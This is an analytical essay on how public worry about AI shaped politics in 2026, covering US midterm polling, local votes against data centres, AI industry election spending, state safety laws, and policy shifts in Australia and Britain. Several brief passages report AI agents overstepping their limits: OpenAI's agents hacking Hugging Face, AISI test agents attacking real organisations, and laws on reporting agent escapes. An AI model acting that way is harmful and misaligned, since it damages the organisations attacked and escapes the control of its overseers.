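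Gallup's ranking also doesn't show how close the issues were. The economy and healthcare ranked highest, with 50 per cent of voters calling each extremely important, and climate change ranked last, with 29 per cent (UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). AI ranked one place above climate change, so at least 29 per cent of voters must have called it extremely important.

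Other polls gave results in between. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh out of 16 issues. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 42 per cent thought limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue, according to bdnews24's *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026). About 4 in 10 wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with 8 in 10 for the cost of living (AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). But when Pew asked voters in July, in an open-ended question, which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, AI was not among the answers that reached 4 per cent.

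AI matters to a lot of voters but is the top priority of very few. Neither fact shows whether AI decided the election, because an issue decides someone's vote only if they would have voted differently, or stayed at home, without it.

Cato notes that people who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote for Democrats. But Gallup found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), so the same pattern would appear even if AI had changed no one's vote. Democrats were also ahead for other reasons. A month before the election, President Trump's approval rating was 30 per cent, and 44 per cent of voters saw their vote as a vote against him (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*).

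Ohio offers a rough test of whether campaigning over data centres makes AI more decisive for voters. Data centres were a big issue in its Senate race, where Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted after attacks on Husted's vote for tax breaks for their developers. Ohio also had more local ballot measures on data centres than any other state. But 55 per cent of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, about the same as nationwide and close to the 53 per cent in Mississippi.

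AI could still have made a difference despite the New York Times/Siena result. If 0.8 per cent of voters had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the gap would have moved by 1.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. Some people who told pollsters that they cared most about the cost of living may also have been thinking of data centres' effect on electricity bills.

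In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three-quarters of people who had voted or planned to vote said they were voting either for Trump or against him. That makes it hard to believe Amundi investment analyst Aidan Yao's claim to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

The clearest sign of public influence came before anyone voted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said he had stopped the permits "in name only" and promised a moratorium, so voters had no major candidate who openly wanted more data centres. Hinojosa won, but Abbott's reversal shows that a politician can give way to public opinion even on an issue that voters rank well below others.

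### Voting on a building

Voters in ten states voted on data centres in 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Free Press Journal, citing a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports that they went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers had slightly different totals. Some measures were bans or moratoriums, while others limited energy use, required a local vote before construction or only advised officials to act.

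These 41 places aren't typical of the country, since people usually put a measure on the ballot only where many of their neighbours are already angry. But opposition is widespread. In the NBC exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities opposed.

Many of the reasons people oppose data centres have little to do with AI and would apply to any factory with the same effects. Opponents told PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that the buildings are loud, lower the value of nearby houses, use a lot of water and energy, and raise utility bills. Some of these complaints are well founded. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, told people who build and invest in AI that typical families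 in America's largest electricity market face bills about $70 a month higher by 2028. He also described Beverly and Jeff Morris of Georgia, whose taps ran dry months after work began on a data centre next door.

In exit polls in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, between 55 and 58 per cent of voters agreed that AI will hurt society. If the national figure is similar, at least 18 per cent of voters oppose a data centre near them without believing that AI will hurt society.

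Still, the two attitudes are connected. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. He campaigns on AI safety, so he has a reason to interpret the vote this way, but his interpretation makes sense. Americans haven't been asked to vote on how OpenAI trains its models, so a measure against a local data centre may be the only chance for someone who fears AI to vote on it.

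Blocking data centres locally is a poor way to make AI safer. A company that can't build in one county can build in the next, and it will test its model no more carefully there. Cato mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Charlton said that local opposition in America had blocked about $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, a small sum compared with what the largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

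Enough local refusals could slow AI development across the United States without anyone in Washington having decided that it should. According to Reuters, Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the country by 2030, so this might happen if Hinojosa keeps her promise and other large states follow. China would have promised nothing in return, and nobody would have checked whether the extra time was used for safety research.

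### Where the industry's money stopped

People and companies in the AI industry gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

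The industry is divided. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants fewer rules and one national framework instead of different laws in each state. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself.

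*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39 per cent.

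It isn't clear what effect the money had. Leading the Future had picked Bores as its first target and could claim a win. But his supporters in the industry spent considerably more than his opponents, and he still lost. His rival also had the backing of the governor, the retiring congressman and a group funded by Michael Bloomberg, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Bores said the attacks had "served to elevate the issue of AI".

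After the primaries, both networks cut back. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win. Leading the Future had about $34 million in hand and spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Brockman pulled out of giving its network another $25 million, and most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who had received more than $2 million in support.

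Sledge quotes campaign-finance experts who think the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for some of the retreat, and a popular industry might have done much the same. Few people vote in primaries, so an advert there can sway a larger share of the vote, and in a safe seat the primary winner is nearly certain to reach Congress. A group that wants allies in Congress also gets better value from backing likely winners than from spending on close races. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's estimate that about three-quarters of AI groups' spending on federal candidates went to primaries.

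The adverts are better evidence that the industry knew it was unpopular. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video advert campaigns. One promoted a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". If voters had liked the industry's position on AI regulation, its committees would have had good reason to mention it.

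Totals for this kind of spending vary, partly because committees pass money to one another. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* notes that Leading the Future's main committee gave $47 million to other committees, so anyone who adds up every committee's payments will count some dollars twice. The article also describes a new Democratic Party rule that doesn't stop outside groups from spending, but requires candidates for the 2028 presidential nomination to promise to denounce certain adverts by those groups if they want to take part in official debates.

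### Loud issues and quiet ones

In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared hundreds of shifts in American public opinion with what the government did next. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often on issues that people paid attention to. In 2014, however, Martin Gilens and Page looked at nearly 1,800 proposed policies and found that rich people and organised interest groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that rich and average Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group is influencing policy.

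Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) helps explain why the public wins some of these contests and loses others. He argues that business usually gets what it wants on technical questions that few voters follow, because its lobbyists know the details and politicians gain nothing by defying them. Once an issue becomes prominent, business loses much of this advantage.

Data centres drew little public attention until people could see and hear them. In April 2026 only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues in November, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). They were roughly right about the ranking, but they may have underestimated how much trouble an issue outside the top three could cause a candidate such as Husted.

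The rules that matter most for loss of control still get little public attention. A law might depend on how much computing power makes a model "frontier", or how soon a company must report that an agent has escaped. Few voters will ever have an opinion about these numbers, while every frontier company will employ someone with a view on them.

States have made binding rules anyway. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Bores's law in New York, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has addressed a more everyday harm by barring employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requiring them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring.

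These laws can reach well beyond the states that pass them. Cato complains that a law from Sacramento or Albany could in effect become federal regulation, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state. This is why the industry's quietest demand, Leading the Future's "national regulatory framework", may be its most important. Reporters quoted by HR NEWS describe the phrase as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, though it sounds like a call for regulation. A weak federal law that cancelled the state ones would leave less regulation than before, but a politician could still present it to worried voters as action on AI.

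The federal government has so far relied on an agreement with technology companies. LBC's *UK will 'heed the warnings' about AI risks* reported that in September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. About two weeks later, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

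The accord came five weeks before an election in which his party was struggling, so voters may have influenced it. A company that breaks California's law can be fined, but one that breaks the accord risks only bad publicity, and only if the breach is discovered. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that governments often give the wider public reassuring symbols and give organised groups the substance. The accord fits that description fairly well, although an external auditor could prove useful if companies give it enough access.

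With Democrats running Congress and Trump in the White House, Cato expects little federal AI legislation and more from the states, where over 1,000 AI bills have already appeared in the last two sessions. Public worry will probably have the most effect in the states, because lobbyists have 50 legislatures to watch.

### Trust as a condition for growth

Governments that want to build AI have to address people who would rather they didn't. In Australia, ministers have made public worry part of their case for building it.

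Charlton said that the greatest threat to Australian AI was a lack of trust, rather than a lack of talent, capital or energy. In a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, only 30 per cent of Australians believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Charlton said people suspected they would carry the risks while others took the rewards, and that their scepticism "is not irrational" until the government can show otherwise.

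Charlton proposes regulating the industry so that it can grow. The government expects data centre developers to bring new renewable power, pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid, consult local people and not complicate access to water. Charlton responds to warnings that this will scare off investors by arguing that without such rules the industry will spend a decade fighting its neighbours, as it has in America.

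This argument is persuasive for data centres because people lose trust over the harms themselves, such as higher bills and dry taps. A developer that supplies its own power removes both the harm and the reason for the complaint.

Public worry works less well as a prompt for regulation when people can't see the danger. If the government regulates because distrust is bad for growth, it has no reason to deal with a serious risk the public hasn't noticed. If the public has noticed the risk, the government can either make AI safer or make people feel safer, and the second is usually cheaper.

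Charlton also overstates how much an AI industry depends on trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of people in Nigeria trust AI, compared with 68 per cent in China, and that trust is low in the United States. If trust mattered more than chips, capital and energy, Nigeria would have a better AI industry than the United States. Australians use AI widely despite what they tell pollsters.

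Australian policy hasn't followed public opinion very closely, either. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, describes how the government worked towards mandatory guardrails for AI in 2023 and 2024, under an industry minister who favoured regulation. The minister lost his job after the 2025 election. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the plan, and by December the government had dropped the guardrails. All this happened after the survey that ranked Australians as the most sceptical people in the world about AI.

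Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, took over the debate in July 2026. He said that the country could decide AI's "social licence", meaning the public's acceptance of an industry on certain terms. But he also said that the only open question was how AI would transform the economy, not whether or when. A licence normally comes from somebody who could have refused it, so if the public can choose only the terms, the government is consulting people about a decision it has already made.

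### The backlash as a test of leadership

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, treats public worry as a test of leadership. Its own polling found that 45 per cent of British adults see AI more as a risk to society, while 16 per cent see it more as an opportunity. The institute thinks these fears are often older anxieties about jobs, bills and incompetent government that people have attached to AI. It wants leaders to prepare workers for change, build institutions that can test AI, and quickly use AI to improve services that people notice. It criticises "knee-jerk responses such as bans and moratoriums".

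The paper's case rests on the "others will" argument: "Frontier AI development will continue regardless of national policy choices." The paper applies this claim to every country, but the game theory and the evidence about China suggest that it is reasonable for Britain and doubtful for the United States.

The institute cites nuclear power as a historical warning, saying that after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, public anxiety and hasty political decisions held the industry back for decades, leaving the world with more pollution and less cheap energy. This is a good example of worry doing harm. But we know that people overestimated the danger of nuclear power because researchers could count the deaths and compare them with deaths from coal. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than any yet built. The example also supports caution, since one bad accident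 can turn the public against a technology for a generation. A government that wanted a large AI industry in 2050 might do well to slow down now if that made a comparable AI accident less likely.

Better services would ease only some worries about AI. A patient who gets an appointment sooner because of AI has a reason to think better of it, but a shorter wait doesn't address the fear that humans will lose control of AI. The institute's proposals for testing and auditing come closer to addressing that fear, provided auditors can refuse to approve a system.

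### What moved British ministers

In spring 2026, British ministers were telling people to adopt AI faster, and Liz Kendall said a pause would be a betrayal. According to LBC, Louise Haigh, the de facto deputy prime minister, was due to tell the Trades Union Congress in September that the government had to listen to warnings from the people building AI. By the end of November, Andy Burnham was asking the world for safeguards to keep AI under human control.

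The government talked more seriously about the danger, but ministers kept the earlier policy. Haigh's speech also praised what AI could do for public services and business, and the government was still investing in British AI companies.

Pressure from voters does not explain the timing well. The British public was already worried in the spring, and no general election was near. One of the largest protests against AI so far, according to the Tony Blair Institute, brought hundreds of people to London's technology district in February, too few to put much pressure on a government.

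Incidents are a better explanation. Between the spring and September, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and AISI's test agents attacked real organisations. In June, Trump also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, which gave allies a different reason to worry about depending on American AI.

Expert warnings are another possible explanation, and the one ministers gave. Haigh referred to the people developing AI, and Burnham read out the conclusion of AISI's letter. Their explanation deserves some doubt, because politicians may prefer to say they are following experts rather than crowds. Experts had also been warning about loss of control for years, yet ministers still promoted adoption in the spring. The incidents probably made the same warnings harder to dismiss.

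Britain also changed its prime minister and its technology secretary between the spring and the autumn, so some of the shift may reflect different people in those jobs. Eight months of evidence from one country isn't enough to separate these causes. Most likely, incidents and experts persuaded ministers, and public worry made it safe for them to say so.

Different pressures also seem to produce different rules. In Australia, where leaders had watched American voters revolt and had powerful unions to satisfy, ministers concentrated on electricity, water and work. In Britain, where the pressure came from AISI and the companies' own staff, the prime minister talked about control. If so, public worry that is mainly about jobs and bills won't by itself lead to rules against loss of control, however strong it becomes.

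### Evidence, consent and adoption

When ministers say that people are right to worry, they could mean that the worry is a sign of real danger, that the public hasn't agreed to the risk, or that worried people won't use AI. Each meaning calls for a different government response.

Public worry is fairly weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that most people would worry if it were, and a 60 per cent chance that they would worry if it weren't, because people often worry about new technology. Learning that most people are worried should then raise our estimate only to about 13 per cent. It doesn't help much that millions of people are worried, because people who have all heard the same news story don't give us separate reasons to believe it. If the news reported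 that OpenAI's agents had hacked a company, the hack would be the evidence, and the public's alarm would add little.

Worry is much better evidence about harms that people experience themselves. Middleton describes an Australian supermarket worker with 30 years' experience who received a written warning because an AI monitoring system flagged mistakes at the checkout. The worker was more accurate than the robots in major distribution centres were advertised to be, and nobody would say what error rate was acceptable. The union learned of this because its members complained, and a laboratory that tests frontier models would never have discovered it.

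Consent doesn't depend on whether the public has estimated the risk correctly. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it is safe. People might accept that AI has only a one in a thousand chance of killing them and still object to a few companies imposing that risk on them for profit. The argument that others will build AI if these companies don't doesn't answer this objection, just as a surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient because another surgeon would.

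A society can't require everyone's consent to every risk, the way a hospital asks each patient to consent to treatment, because then nobody could build a road. People waiting for a cure haven't agreed to a slowdown in AI either. Democracies let elected representatives decide, within limits that protect individuals, so the public's refusal counts most when it comes through a vote or a law. A refusal expressed in a poll counts for less, especially when many of the people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast use it every day. But using AI isn't the same as agreeing to the risk. An office worker may use it because her manager insists, and frontier AI would be no safer if she stopped.

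Representatives can only consent for their own citizens. American voters can at least remove a president who takes reckless risks with AI, but Australians and Nigerians have no such vote, even though they would also suffer any resulting catastrophe. An international agreement is the closest they can get to being consulted, which gives middle powers a good reason to seek one even if they have little to offer in return.

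Finally, worry can be an obstacle to adoption, which is how Kendall treated it in June when she said that worries about jobs could hold adoption back. Treating worry this way can serve the public. If patients refuse a hospital tool that finds strokes sooner because of something they read about killer robots, they may die as a result, and a minister who corrects the mistake helps them.

Governments run into trouble when they treat public worry only as an obstacle to AI adoption. Suppose an advertising campaign halved public worry about AI without making any system safer. A government that cared only about adoption would call the campaign a success, but it would have done nothing to reduce the danger. If the adverts were misleading, the campaign would also make consent worse, because people who are misled about a risk haven't really agreed to it.

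Voters can therefore check what a minister means by asking what the government would do differently if nobody were worried. Charlton's rules on data centres mostly pass this test, because a family's electricity bill would be just as high if the family didn't know why. A plan that consists mostly of telling people about the benefits fails, because it mainly addresses the worry itself.

### "The public doesn't understand AI"

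Many people in government and industry think public worry deserves little weight because the public knows so little about AI. They have some evidence. Many Americans believe China is ahead in AI. Only 24 per cent of Australians have had any training in AI, and Australians are the least interested of 47 nationalities in learning more. The Tony Blair Institute says that people connect data centres with rising bills "whether or not the causal connection exists".

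Knowing more about AI wouldn't necessarily make people worry less, because people who know little can miss real dangers as easily as they can imagine false ones. The employees of frontier companies know more about AI than almost anyone, and many of them have asked for the means to slow it down. AISI's directors, whose staff test the strongest models, were worried enough to write to the prime minister. Someone who learned all of this might become more worried.

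Some questions about AI aren't technical. An expert can estimate how likely an accident is, but has no special authority on how much risk is worth taking for faster growth, or on who should bear it. Most people decide whether to fly without knowing how a jet engine works. They rely on inspectors, and they would be right to object if the airline inspected itself. A large majority of Americans want roughly the same arrangement for AI, with independent safety standards, and they don't need to understand neural networks to ask for it.

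The objection is stronger when the public chooses the method. People who want AI to stay under human control may vote to keep a data centre out of their county, and a company will then train the same model in Malaysia. So governments have good reason to take the public's aims more seriously than its choice of methods. Ministers therefore have some freedom to reject a popular measure that wouldn't work, as long as they propose one that would. British ministers, for example, could set up the regulator that the Commons committee proposed, though few voters have asked for it by name.
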